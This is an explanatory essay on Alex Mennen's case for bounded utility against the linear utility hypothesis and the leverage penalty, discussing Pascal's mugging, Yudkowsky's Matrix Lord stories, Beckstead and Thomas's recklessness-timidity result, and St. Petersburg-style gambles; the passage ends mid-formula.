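# Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty: Alex Mennen's case for bounded utility

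## What are the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage penalty?

The linear utility hypothesis is the claim that a life or an experience contributes the same amount of value whatever else exists, so a thousand identical worlds are worth exactly a thousand times as much as one. The leverage penalty is the rule that the more people you could affect if a hypothesis were true, the less probable you should consider it before seeing any evidence. Alex Mennen, who named the linear utility hypothesis, argued against both ideas in two posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The dispute centers on Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about tiny chances of enormous goods.

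### Expected utility

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and take the option with the highest total. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, gives the example of a fair coin flip in which you gain $6 on heads and lose $4 on tails. The flip is worth 0.5 × $6 − 0.5 × $4 = $1, and declining is worth $0, so you accept.

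Dollars are a poor measure of value, though, and the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed using the logarithm of a person's wealth instead. The web page *Daniel Bernoulli's Utility* applies this to someone with 100 ducats in savings who can bet 50 on a coin toss at even money. The bet would leave them with either 50 or 150 ducats, and the average of log 50 and log 150 is the logarithm of about 86.6. The bet is fair in ducats, but for this person it is about as bad as losing 13 of them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the agent prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average of these numbers. That average is the gamble's expected utility.

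The usual justification for having a utility function is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't determine the function's shape, which may be a straight line, a logarithm, or a curve that flattens out completely. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On expected utility* similarly argues that the theory constrains how your choices fit together, but you still have to decide what is worth what. People had pointed Mennen to the theorem as a defence of linear utility, and he dismissed that as a non sequitur.

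### Straight lines and ceilings

Mennen's own illustration is a planet on which some humans and other animals live for a while before going extinct. Let the difference in utility between that planet and nothing at all be 1 unit. Then under the linear utility hypothesis, n copies of the planet are worth n units. More generally, you can work out the value of a universe by scoring each local patch of experience on its own and adding the scores:

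U(universe) = u(patch 1) + u(patch 2) + u(patch 3) + …

No patch's score depends on what the other patches contain.

The linear utility hypothesis is different from the claim that utility is linear in money, which hardly anyone believes. A second million dollars does less for you than the first because you have already bought the things you most wanted. But the billionth happy person is as happy as the first, which gives the hypothesis much of its appeal. Utility functions also determine preferences between gambles, so an agent who accepts the hypothesis is indifferent between n copies of the planet for certain and a coin flip between 2n copies and nothing, however large n is.

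Mennen instead favours bounded utility, meaning utility that never exceeds some fixed finite number, however good the outcome. A commenter on one of the early LessWrong discussions suggested taking any utility f that starts at zero and has no ceiling, and replacing it with f/(f + 1). If f counts planets, one planet then has utility 0.5, nine have 0.9, ninety-nine have 0.99, and no number of planets reaches 1. More planets are still always better, but the agent would never give up one certain planet for a chance below one half at any number of planets. That is extremely cautious, but a bounded utility function can be much less so. With n/(n + K) and a huge K, the curve is almost straight when the number of lives n is far below K, and bends only beyond that. So a person can treat saving 20,000 birds as worth about ten times saving 2,000, as many people think we should, and still have bounded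 utility. The linear utility hypothesis is the much stronger claim that utility stays proportional to the number of lives, however large that number gets.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises the concern that an agent that reached its maximum utility would find every further action equally worthless, and might stop moving and starve. This applies only if the agent can reach the maximum. If its utility approaches a limit without reaching it, the agent always has something to gain.

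### Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal argued that an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God a good bet at almost any odds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and the founder of LessWrong, wanted a version without infinities. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), he imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and otherwise threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a stupendous number of people. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), he changed the threat to an offer. A poorly dressed man in the street claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world and many others as computer simulations, and promises to save a stupendous number of simulated people for five dollars. He has no evidence. Almost everyone would walk on, but if the number of people is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability that he is telling the truth seems to favour paying.

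In 2007, Yudkowsky was concerned about machines. You or I would dismiss the stranger, but a program that actually chose by expected utility would have no instinct to do so, and a philosopher's joke might outweigh everything else in its calculations.

The obvious reply is that the story is wildly improbable. The standard way to make this precise is to write the hypothesis as a computer program and halve its prior probability, the probability before any evidence, for every bit in the shortest version. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,048,576. This penalty can offset surprisingly big promises, such as an offer to save a googol (10^100) lives. A Matrix Lord is easy to mention but would be complicated to specify, because the program would have to include the laws of the higher universe and his state of mind. If that takes more than 332 bits, the prior falls below 10^−100 and the offer is worth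 less than one life.

If he instead offers a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, the hypothesis would need something like a googol bits to cancel it. By Yudkowsky's reckoning, that is a hundred billion billion times the number of atoms in the observable universe. His story is far shorter. If it takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10^−301, and multiplying the googolplex by that subtracts only 301 from the exponent, which is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

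Even a googolplex is small by the standards of this literature, which borrows a notation from the computer scientist Donald Knuth. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation:

3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of exponents of 3 more than seven trillion layers high. The 2007 mugger used four arrows. A very short program can compute any of these numbers, so mentioning one barely lengthens a hypothesis. An extra arrow adds only a few bits, so a complexity penalty lowers the hypothesis's probability by too little to offset the much higher stakes.

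Several commenters thought in 2007 that the stranger could just as easily do the opposite of what he promises, so the two possibilities would cancel. Yudkowsky answered that they would have to cancel almost perfectly. The man did say "save", which is at least faint evidence that he would save people rather than kill them, and with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the faintest imbalance would determine the choice.

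Expected utility can be undefined even if no mugger appears, which is a bigger problem than losing five dollars. To find the expected utility of any action, you add up contributions from every hypothesis, including the strange ones. The sum converges, meaning that it settles on one finite value, only if the contributions eventually shrink fast enough. When possible utilities grow faster than probabilities fall, the contributions get bigger instead, and there is no total to use in comparing actions.

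This general problem is why Yudkowsky disliked the best-known academic version, Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009). In it, a mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. Pascal says that his utility is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. After he puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will deliver on any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. That is an expected 100 happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one. Yudkowsky complained that 1,000 quadrillion is only 10^18. He would happily assign a random person less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of being a Matrix Lord, so he could reject the offer. Only a number built by exponentiating at least twice is large enough to outweigh the complexity penalty.

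### Where the leverage penalty comes from

In a 2007 comment, the economist Robin Hanson suggested looking at the mugger's claim to power instead of the size of the world he described. Worlds with vast numbers of people may be perfectly likely, but it is suspicious that one particular person's choice should determine what happens to them all. A reply in the same thread worked out the arithmetic, and Yudkowsky, who credits Hanson with the rationale, later named the result the leverage penalty.

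Take a world of n people in which one person holds the fate of all the others. Pick somebody from it at random, and the chance of having picked that person is 1/n. Before looking at any evidence about who you are, you should regard yourself in the same way. So if c is the probability that such a world exists at all, the probability that it exists and you are the one in control is c/n. Let each life be worth v. The expected value of doing as the mugger asks is then

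(c/n) × (n × v) = c × v

and n has dropped out. He can add as many arrows as he likes without making the offer more attractive. *Pascal's Muggle* has a looser version that allows for shared responsibility. If up to ten people can count as jointly responsible for an outcome, and up to ten separate decisions can each determine a person's fate, the ceiling becomes 100/n. At these sizes the extra factor of a hundred makes no difference.

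A prior that includes this penalty, called a leverage prior, still allows fairly extraordinary beliefs. Yudkowsky considered whether the roughly hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for a future of about 10^80 centuries of life. He put the prior probability of this at around 10^−68. About 226 bits of evidence can overcome that prior, and human eyes take in roughly a megabit every second, so looking around the room provides enough evidence.

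### The sky splits open

The case is different for a googolplex lives, as a story by Yudkowsky shows. A man who accepts the leverage penalty turns the mugger down because he puts his chance of affecting a googolplex people at about one in a googolplex. The sky then tears open to show the mugger seated at a console, but the man still refuses. He is willing to believe that the mugger is a Matrix Lord, but not that the lives are real, because no sight could be a googolplex times more likely if they were real than if they were not. The chance that his neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the scene would always be greater than one in a googolplex.

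A few days later, a colleague at his physics institute shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. He works out that if they were true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create about a googolplex people. That would give present-day humans too much leverage, so he concludes that the equations must be wrong. I think most readers would agree that this scene damages the case for the leverage penalty more than the first, because it involves no magic and he rejects an ordinary scientific theory only because of what it would allow someone to do later.

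Yudkowsky then found that the penalty is less paralysing than his story suggests. Suppose the mugger claims that 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake, and the hole in the sky is a billion times likelier if he is honest than if he is lying. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, raises the chance that he is honest from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3. Multiplying that chance by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives a billion expected lives for five dollars. The man therefore pays, although he is still practically certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky admitted to feeling "a bit nervous" about this. He expected that in the man's place he would discard the near-zero prior altogether and start listening to the mugger, which he called a super-update.

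Yudkowsky accepted the leverage penalty anyway, because he could find no other way to make expected utilities converge. It has to be combined with the complexity penalty. Under the leverage penalty alone, a 1/N chance of saving N lives contributes one expected life for every N, so the sum over all N diverges. If each term also shrinks with the length of its hypothesis, the sum should converge. Yudkowsky offered this as his best current idea for an AI's prior, but called it weak even by his own standards. He labelled the question "semi-open" and later changed that to "wide-open".

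### Mennen's two posts

Yudkowsky thought that refusing to pay committed him to a probability of about 1/3↑↑↑3 that the mugger was telling the truth. Refusing makes sense when that probability times the gain is less than the value of five dollars. If 3↑↑↑3 lives are worth 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one life, the probability must be absurdly small. But if utility has a ceiling, it need not be. If no outcome could be worth more than a trillion times as much as gaining five dollars, anyone who puts the probability below one in a trillion can refuse without needing a leverage penalty.

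In his first post, published on 14 December 2017, Mennen argued from people's choices that human utility is bounded. He also rejected the leverage penalty, both as an explanation of why people refuse the mugger and as a reason for an ideal agent to refuse. Some readers objected to the last part, while others concluded that they ought to pay. In his reply on 26 February 2018, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Mennen conceded that he had been wrong to set convergence aside and consider only a few salient outcomes. His main argument was now that expected utility sums fail to converge if utility is linear, so the hypothesis gives an agent no coherent preference between paying the mugger and walking away.

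## Do people's choices show that utility is bounded?

Mennen treated a utility function as a summary of what someone would choose. If people would turn down a gamble with the higher expected utility under the linear hypothesis, the hypothesis is wrong about what they value. His first post describes three such choices, based on what he expects people to pick rather than on a survey.

### A sure civilisation or a bigger gamble

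Suppose humanity can certainly grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people living long and happy lives. The alternative is a 10% chance of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of going extinct right now. If every life adds the same utility and extinction counts as zero, the two options are worth:

sure thing: 10^100

gamble: 0.1 × 10^102 + 0.9 × 0 = 10^101

So the gamble is ten times better. Mennen expects almost everyone to take the sure thing and to think the gamble is crazy. The usual reasons for ignoring the mugger don't apply here, because a one-in-ten chance is ordinary.

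One commenter tentatively favoured the gamble and suspected that people who refuse it are comparing the exponents, 100 and 102, which look nearly equal. Another objected that extinction is far worse than zero, because it destroys everything humanity might have become. If extinction is worth −X, the gamble is worth 10^101 − 0.9X, which is less than 10^100 only if X is more than 10^101, or ten times the value of the sure civilisation. Mennen replied that the linear hypothesis does not allow an extra penalty, and that large enough populations would outweigh any fixed one. For example, if X is 10^102 and both populations are a thousand times bigger, the sure option is worth 10^103 and the gamble about 10^104.

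The commenter then said that no finite number of lives would justify a 90% chance of extinction. Mennen called this a reasonable value judgement, but one that the linear hypothesis does not predict. The judgement implies an upper bound on the utility of any population. If extinction has zero utility, someone who refuses a 10% chance of any population, however large, can't value any population at more than ten times the civilisation they would be certain to keep by refusing.

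Refusing Mennen's single gamble shows much less. If your utility is the logarithm of the population plus one, the sure thing has a utility of 100 and the gamble about 10, so you refuse even though your utility is unbounded. You could also value lives linearly and refuse because you dislike risk. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) discusses a theory by Lara Buchak in which people adjust each probability for risk before multiplying it by utility. Someone who gives a 10% chance the weight of a 0.1% chance would value the gamble at only 10^99. But this theory gives up ordinary expected utility and remains vulnerable to the mugger, because a large enough prize makes up for however little weight a tiny probability receives.

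### Living the same year again

Mennen's second choice is between living normally for n more years and living one normal year, then repeating it n more times, with your memories of it erased before each repeat. If the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, some year must be at least as good as the average, and repeating that one would be at least as good as living them all. Mennen expects nearly everyone to choose the ordinary life, even if they think the coming year will be better than most, because people care about how their experiences fit together.

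This is evidence against valuing each piece of experience separately, but someone who wants an endless variety of experiences could still have unbounded utility. A commenter suggested keeping a linear term for the experiences and adding another term for the relations between them. Mennen thought the idea might be worth developing, but thought his other examples still counted against it.

A possible reason for value to level off came up in the same exchange. The commenter doubted that running a perfect simulated experience a second time adds anything. Mennen would not go that far, but he thought the marginal value of experiences falls faster the more similar they are. In a big enough population, new lives would presumably resemble many existing ones. But the commenter also found it condescending to tell someone that their experience matters less because someone else has had a similar one.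 A pig on a factory farm wants to stop suffering, however many other pigs are suffering in the same way.

### The mugger as a test

Mennen thought there was no better test of whether utility is bounded than Pascal's mugging, in which a person is asked to accept a well-understood loss, such as $5, in exchange for a ludicrously unlikely promise that keeps getting larger. He believed that basically everyone would refuse however large the promise became, and concluded that utility is bounded, which is a stronger claim than that it isn't linear.

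The argument depends on a short piece of algebra. Let A be keeping your $5, B be losing it for nothing, and C be losing it and getting what the mugger promised. If he is honest with probability p, paying has the higher expected utility when

p × U(C) + (1 − p) × U(B) > U(A)

which rearranges to

U(C) > U(B) + (U(A) − U(B))/p

If utility has no upper bound, then for any p, some C is good enough. A ceiling M on utility rules this out, because no C is good enough once p falls below (U(A) − U(B))/(M − U(B)). So an agent's utility is unbounded exactly when the agent is willing to take the gamble at any fixed probability, provided the prize is big enough. Beckstead and Thomas prove essentially the same equivalence and call this willingness recklessness.

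But the algebra keeps p fixed while the prize grows, and a real listener might trust the mugger less as he promises more. With a leverage penalty, p falls in proportion to the number of lives, so even someone with linear utility can refuse every promise. Refusal therefore doesn't show that utility is bounded if p falls this way, and Mennen needs his separate argument against the penalty to rule that out.

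A variation on the extinction gamble avoids this difficulty. It stipulates a constant 10% chance of success and lets the larger civilisation grow without limit. If someone refuses at every size, their utility has an upper bound, and a shrinking probability can't explain the refusal. Mennen's example stops at 10^102, so it doesn't show whether most people would keep refusing.

### How much a ceiling explains

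Suppose an agent values lives by the bounded curve U(n) = n/(n + K), where n is the number of lives saved or created. If K is 10^15, a value chosen purely for illustration, the curve is almost straight for any number of lives we normally deal with. In the extinction gamble, the sure civilisation has a utility of almost 1 and the gamble has an expected utility of just under 0.1, so this agent refuses the gamble. It would also refuse with any other K below 10^101.

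The mugger is harder to dismiss, because a ceiling on utility only guarantees that the agent refuses him when the probability p that he keeps his promise is low enough, and that threshold may be far lower than the probability you actually assign. Suppose that $5 given to a good charity saves a thousandth of a life, which on this curve is worth 10^−18. The mugger can never offer a utility above 1, so the agent turns him down whenever p is below 10^−18, however many lives he promises. But if p is one in a trillion, a promise of slightly more than a billion lives is enough to get the $5. For the agent to refuse every promise at that probability, K would have to be no more than a billion, which is fewer than the number of people now alive. Saving two billion people would then be only a third better than saving one billion.

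### Reasons to distrust the refusal

A commenter on Mennen's post argued that first reactions can't settle what we value. A thousand lives at risk may feel as urgent as ten thousand, but on reflection we think this is a mistake and try to correct it. Mennen answered that overriding an intuition requires a reason, and that we have one for small numbers. We would weigh 1,000 lives against 10,000 in the same way if a few thousand more or fewer people were alive, so utility can't curve sharply over that range. He had seen no convincing argument that the same holds for astronomical numbers. He also noted that people who discuss Pascal's mugger are usually looking for a way to justify refusing, and rarely treat "I did the multiplication and should pay" as a solution.

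Experiments suggest that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, their refusal to pay the mugger is weak evidence about their values. Their choices in the extinction gamble are better evidence because its probabilities are ordinary, although nobody can picture 10^100 people.

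*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a later LessWrong post, relies on introspection instead. When its author tries to imagine an ideal world, each improvement seems to add less than the last, as if approaching an optimum. A commenter replied that a ceiling low enough to matter in practice looks like scope insensitivity (a failure to care about how many people are affected), while one so high that it takes Knuth's up-arrow notation to write makes no practical difference. The author put the ceiling somewhat above the best future they hope for. By the arithmetic above, a ceiling that high might well leave you paying the mugger.

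Some people would rather keep linear utility and ignore tiny probabilities. One commenter on Mennen's post did this with a cutoff, while admitting it was an ad hoc patch. The problem is deciding what counts as one outcome. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible cutoff, but you can divide those years into countless slightly different versions, each with a probability below the cutoff. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Even then, a chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the cutoff is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above the cutoff, of creating one life. And with a cutoff of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a big enough prize still beats any guaranteed outcome.

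Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a reply to Mennen, has a more practical explanation. He would refuse the mugger at first, even though he thinks the chance of a real Matrix Lord is much higher than five in a googolplex. If the sky then split open, he would pay, mainly because the mugger could no longer profit from lying, since tearing a hole in the sky must cost more than $5. Mowshowitz thinks you should choose as if you were setting a policy that other people can anticipate. Robbers carry guns because people give money to robbers with guns, and they would carry bananas instead if that worked. Someone who pays for large unsupported claims will likewise attract more of them.

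This is a plausible account of why ordinary people refuse, and it weakens Mennen's claim that refusal reveals a ceiling. It is less convincing for someone with linear utility. A commenter in Mowshowitz's thread pointed out that hardly anyone tries this trick in real life, and that a person worried about fraud could limit payments instead of refusing. If 3↑↑↑3 lives were 3↑↑↑3 times as important as one, you would keep paying every fraud and try to raise more money to do so, because one of them might be genuine. Mowshowitz answered a similar objection by saying that his decision is also linked to those of people in other simulated worlds, and of the Matrix Lords themselves, so the harm from a bad policy is astronomical too. That makes the stakes huge on both sides, but it doesn't show that the harm is larger. He agreed that bounded utility would also let him refuse to pay, and said he was deliberately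 exploring the case without it.

### What a ceiling costs

Beckstead and Thomas imagine that on your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999^2. Each further swap also multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with probability below 10^−21, and you die that night.

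Each swap looks like a good deal, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. You can be timid, and at some point refuse a slightly riskier ticket however large the prize. You can be reckless, and prefer the final ticket or one like it with a bigger prize. Or you can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. An expected utility maximiser with bounded utility is timid. If we apply the earlier curve to years of life, with K still at 10^15, the agent makes 18 swaps and stops with a 98.2% chance of 10^18 years. That seems sensible, but the agent would then refuse another 0.1% of risk, however many more years it was offered.

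Their coin-toss example is harder to accept. Suppose that 10 billion happy years would take you extremely close to your ceiling. You can have 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, or 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. So near the ceiling, the extra years are worth almost nothing to you, so avoiding the extra second of misery can matter more and lead you to choose the 10 billion.

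It also makes choices depend on people you can't affect. With no other lives to count, the agent with K = 10^15 prefers 10^15 new lives for certain, with a utility of 0.5, to a 60% chance of three times as many, with an expected utility of 0.45. Now add 10^18 good lives that ended long ago in a distant galaxy. These put the agent on a flatter and much straighter part of the curve, where the gamble is worth about 1.8 times as much as the sure thing, so the agent now takes the gamble. Wilkinson makes this objection using ancient Egypt as the example, and finds it absurd that you might have to research how well the Egyptians lived before deciding how to help people today.

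Wilkinson's other objection to a ceiling is that multiplying all the stakes by the same number can reverse a preference. On the same curve, a 90% chance of two lives is better than one life for certain, but a 90% chance of 2 × 10^16 lives is worse than 10^16 lives for certain. Wilkinson assumes that an additional identical life is always worth the same, so he sees no reason for the preference to reverse. Mennen denies that assumption. Neither objection shows that Mennen is inconsistent, but both make clearer what he has to accept. The one about ancient Egypt should trouble many people who would also refuse the extinction gamble.

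Letting utility be unbounded and ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't solve the problem either. Wilkinson considers someone who is very uncertain how much good happened in the ancient Indus Valley. He shows that if this uncertainty has the right shape, with large enough chances of extreme values, adding it to both a long shot and a sure thing can make the long shot at least as likely as the sure thing to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. The long shot must then be better. Yet this person knows that if they did enough archaeology to remove the uncertainty, they would judge the long shot no better, whatever they found.

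Mennen needs a limit on how bad outcomes can get, as well as on how good they can get. Yudkowsky's original mugger threatened to kill people, and refusing him however many people he threatens requires a limit on the bad side. Beckstead and Thomas find this limit even less plausible than one on good outcomes, since extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

But they don't conclude that we should be reckless. If any sure finite good is worse than a tiny chance of some larger finite good, it is also worse than the same tiny chance of an infinite one. They imagine descendants who must choose between building a utopia and researching how to achieve infinite value, which they are almost certain is impossible. Reckless descendants would probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue until they were completely certain it was hopeless.

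Even someone persuaded by Mennen may still be reckless. Suppose you think utility is probably bounded but give the linear view a 1% chance of being right. Beckstead and Thomas show that if you treat uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty, and always follow your theories when they agree, your overall utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. A bounded function plus any positive multiple of an unbounded one is unbounded, so you are still reckless. You could avoid this by acting only on the theory you find most likely. Beckstead and Thomas also note that their argument can be taken as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty at all.

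## Can a leverage penalty rescue linear utility?

Mennen objected to the leverage penalty as a reason to refuse Pascal's mugger. He argued that people don't hold the tiny probabilities it requires, and that it wouldn't stop an ideal agent with linear utility from paying.

### Betting on the mugger's word

Suppose the mugger has torn open the sky. He then adds that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some other unlikely claim, X, is also true. Later you can bet on X with somebody else. Mennen expects you would be confused and cautious, but would think you had learned something about X and would bet on it at good enough odds.

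Say X had a 1 in 1,000 chance before the mugger spoke, so a bet on X at 200 to 1 was a bad one. If you now think there is a 1% chance that he is honest, X is about 1.1% likely and the bet is good. With a leverage prior, the chance that he is honest is still only about a billion divided by 3↑↑↑3, so X stays at 1 in 1,000 and you decline. The number of lives at stake could still justify paying the mugger, but the stakes in a bet for ordinary money are too small to offset such a tiny probability.

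Yudkowsky could accept all this, since he expected to super-update and abandon the tiny prior. Mennen replied that anyone who expects to do this never had the tiny prior. If your probabilities are consistent, the one you hold today must be at least the chance of seeing some evidence multiplied by the probability you would hold afterwards. Mennen supposed a chance of 10^−12 of seeing such a sky, and a 1 in 1,000 chance afterwards that the mugger is honest:

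P(honest) ≥ 10^−12 × 10^−3 = 10^−15

If your probability today is 1/3↑↑↑3, the chance that you will ever have good reason to raise it to 10^−15 is at most 10^15/3↑↑↑3. If you think a hole in the sky would persuade you, you believe this chance is far higher.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger makes a version of this argument. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could never favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10^(10^26) to 1. So if what he saw in the sky could persuade the man, the mugger says, his prior must already be at least 1 in 10^(10^26), which is high enough to justify paying when 3↑↑↑3 lives are at stake. Yudkowsky still refuses to pay. He admits this is incoherent, but thinks it is acceptable for a mind with limited computing power.

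Yudkowsky thought that strong evidence for something you had considered absurdly improbable should make you doubt your original estimate, but only if you actually see the evidence rather than imagine it. He compared this to mathematics. You might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true until someone shows you a lemma, an intermediate result, that clearly follows from your axioms and clearly implies the theorem. You then give the theorem and the lemma together a 90% chance. Two claims can't be likelier together than one of them is alone, so your estimates conflict, but only because you had missed a consequence of your own axioms.

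Mennen pointed out that in the mathematical case, thinking of the lemma is enough, so thinking about the hole in the sky should change your estimate today. This seems right. Limited computing power excuses someone who has never considered the possibility, but Yudkowsky had described it in detail.

Yudkowsky's other defence was that probabilities must sum to 1, so some must be minuscule. Mennen answered that complexity priors also sum to 1, and that nobody can consider as many as 10^(10^26) mutually exclusive hypotheses. He suggested never giving an empirical hypothesis a probability below about 1 in 10^(10^26), and thought that claims simple enough to appear in thought experiments deserve much higher probabilities. He called this a "strong Cromwell's rule", after the statisticians' advice not to give probability zero to anything that might be true. With linear utility, a stake of 3↑↑↑3 lives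 would dominate the decision even at this minimum probability.

Mennen also took Yudkowsky's nervousness about paying $5 for a 10^9/3↑↑↑3 chance of doing any good as an admission that his utility is bounded. An agent with linear utility would gladly make that trade. But Yudkowsky seems to have been uncomfortable with the probability rather than the payment. In his preferred version of the story, he still pays the $5 and asks if he can pay another $20 for some further requests.

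### One Matrix Lord and many copies

Mennen's second objection relies on updateless decision theory, the view that you should follow the policy that looks best before you see any evidence. He imagines a world with 3↑↑↑3 copies of you. A Matrix Lord disguised as an ordinary man approaches one copy, describes his powers without offering proof, and asks for $5. If that copy refuses, he kills all the others. Nothing like this happens to any other copy.

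The leverage penalty reflects how unlikely you are to be the one person in N with so much power. But a policy covers every copy of you, including the one who meets the Matrix Lord, so your chance of being that copy doesn't matter. If the world containing that copy has a prior probability of q, a policy of paying saves about q × N lives in expectation. That world is easy to describe, so q is far larger than 1/N, and paying seems clearly better. Meeting a mugger is strong evidence that you aren't in that world, because almost nobody there meets one, but an updateless agent doesn't change its policy in response to that evidence.

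A commenter pointed out that Mennen had left out the false muggers. Consider another world with N copies of you and no Matrix Lords, where ordinary liars approach one copy in 10 billion. If its prior probability is r, and $5 is again worth a thousandth of a life, then:

gain from paying = q × N

cost of paying = r × N × 10^−10 × 10^−3 = r × N × 10^−13

N appears on both sides, so its size no longer matters. You should refuse if the world of liars is more than ten trillion times as likely as the Matrix Lord's. This has much the same effect as a leverage penalty. The commenter added that you might still pay if the sky split open, because liars who can do that are so rare. Mennen conceded the point.

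In his follow-up, Mennen answered with a world containing N² copies of you. Matrix Lords approach N of them, and each controls the fate of N others. Nobody else meets a mugger. In this world, paying saves about N² lives, which far outweighs the cost of paying false muggers in a world of only N copies. A defender of the penalty can reply with a world of N² copies and only false muggers, which makes it better to refuse. Mennen can then propose N³ copies, N² of whom meet a Matrix Lord, and so on. Each world takes only slightly longer to describe than the last, so its probability falls much more slowly than the stakes rise.

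The answer therefore depends on where you stop. Mennen compared this to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which has no sum. It seems to equal 0 if you group it as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, and 1 if you group it as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …. The mugger's series is even worse, because its terms keep growing. So linear utility doesn't imply that you should pay or that you should refuse, and readers who thought it implied they should pay were also mistaken.

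You can also look at this from the position of a single person, but then you need a rule for reasoning about who you might be. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of some group of people in whichever world exists. Under the self-indication assumption, you also consider a world more likely the more people it contains who might be you. Mennen illustrates the difference with a fair coin that determines whether one person or two people exist. Everyone can bet on which, winning w if there are two people and losing l if there is one. If winnings matter equally whoever gets them, the policy of betting is worth

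½ × 2 × w − ½ × 1 × l = w − l/2

So the bet is worth taking as long as l is less than 2w, which means accepting odds up to 2:1. The self-indication assumption supports the same odds, because it gives the two-person world a probability of 2/3. The self-sampling assumption leaves the probability at 1/2, so it supports only even odds.

With a suitable choice of group, the self-sampling assumption also gives the mugger a probability of about 1/N of being honest. But the coin example suggests that someone with linear utility should bet as the self-indication assumption recommends. Under that assumption, the probability that he is honest is the expected number of people who meet honest muggers divided by the expected number who meet any mugger. If the expected population is infinite, this ratio may be undefined. Someone who rejects updateless reasoning can keep the self-sampling assumption and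 the penalty, but will turn down bets that everyone could have profited from on average.

### Gambles with infinitely many outcomes

Unbounded utility also causes trouble in gambles without a mugger. As a commenter on Mennen's first post noted, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. You can meet their conditions and have unbounded utility, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that your utility function will describe your preferences about gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

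The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious theorem, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) sets out its axioms. You must rank all your options consistently, and when comparing two options, you must ignore any event in which they give the same result. Your judgements of likelihood must not depend on the size of the prize. It must also be possible to divide the possibilities into parts so small that changing the result in any one of them never reverses a strict preference. For options with finitely many results, these axioms allow unbounded utility. A seventh axiom concerns only options with infinitely many results. It requires, roughly, that if you like one option at least as much as every result another could give, you like it at least as much as the other option. Adding this axiom forces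 utility to be bounded.

The St. Petersburg game shows why. You toss a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …), which is therefore infinite, although the prize is always finite. If A and B are two separate games of this kind, A is better than any prize B could give, even with one unit added. By the seventh axiom, A is at least as good as B with an extra unit, and so better than B. By the same reasoning, B is better than A, which is a contradiction.

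Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show how this can lead someone to lose money. Lin values money linearly and has a ticket for game A. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket for game B and add $100, so she spends $50 on travel to make the exchange. At the door, she learns that B has paid only $16, so the swap would give her $116. Her own ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she would refuse the swap whatever B had paid, and she goes home $50 poorer.

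Russell and Isaacs think such cases count against Lin's preferences for the same reasons that usually lead people to accept expected utility. Their condition rules out any endless sequence of outcomes in which each is at least twice as good as the last. Under linear utility, 1 planet, 2 planets, 4 planets and so on form such a sequence. But they don't conclude that utility must be bounded, because somebody could coherently consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. They also distrust intuitions about tiny chances of huge rewards, so their argument supports Mennen's follow-up much better than his first post.

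Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar contradiction from few assumptions. Let X₀ be a baseline and X₁ something better. Let each later outcome be so good that a coin flip between it and X₀ beats the previous outcome for certain. With linear utility, X₀ could be nothing and the others could be 3, 9 and 27 planets, and so on. Consider the gamble

L = ½X₁ + ¼X₂ + ⅛X₃ + …

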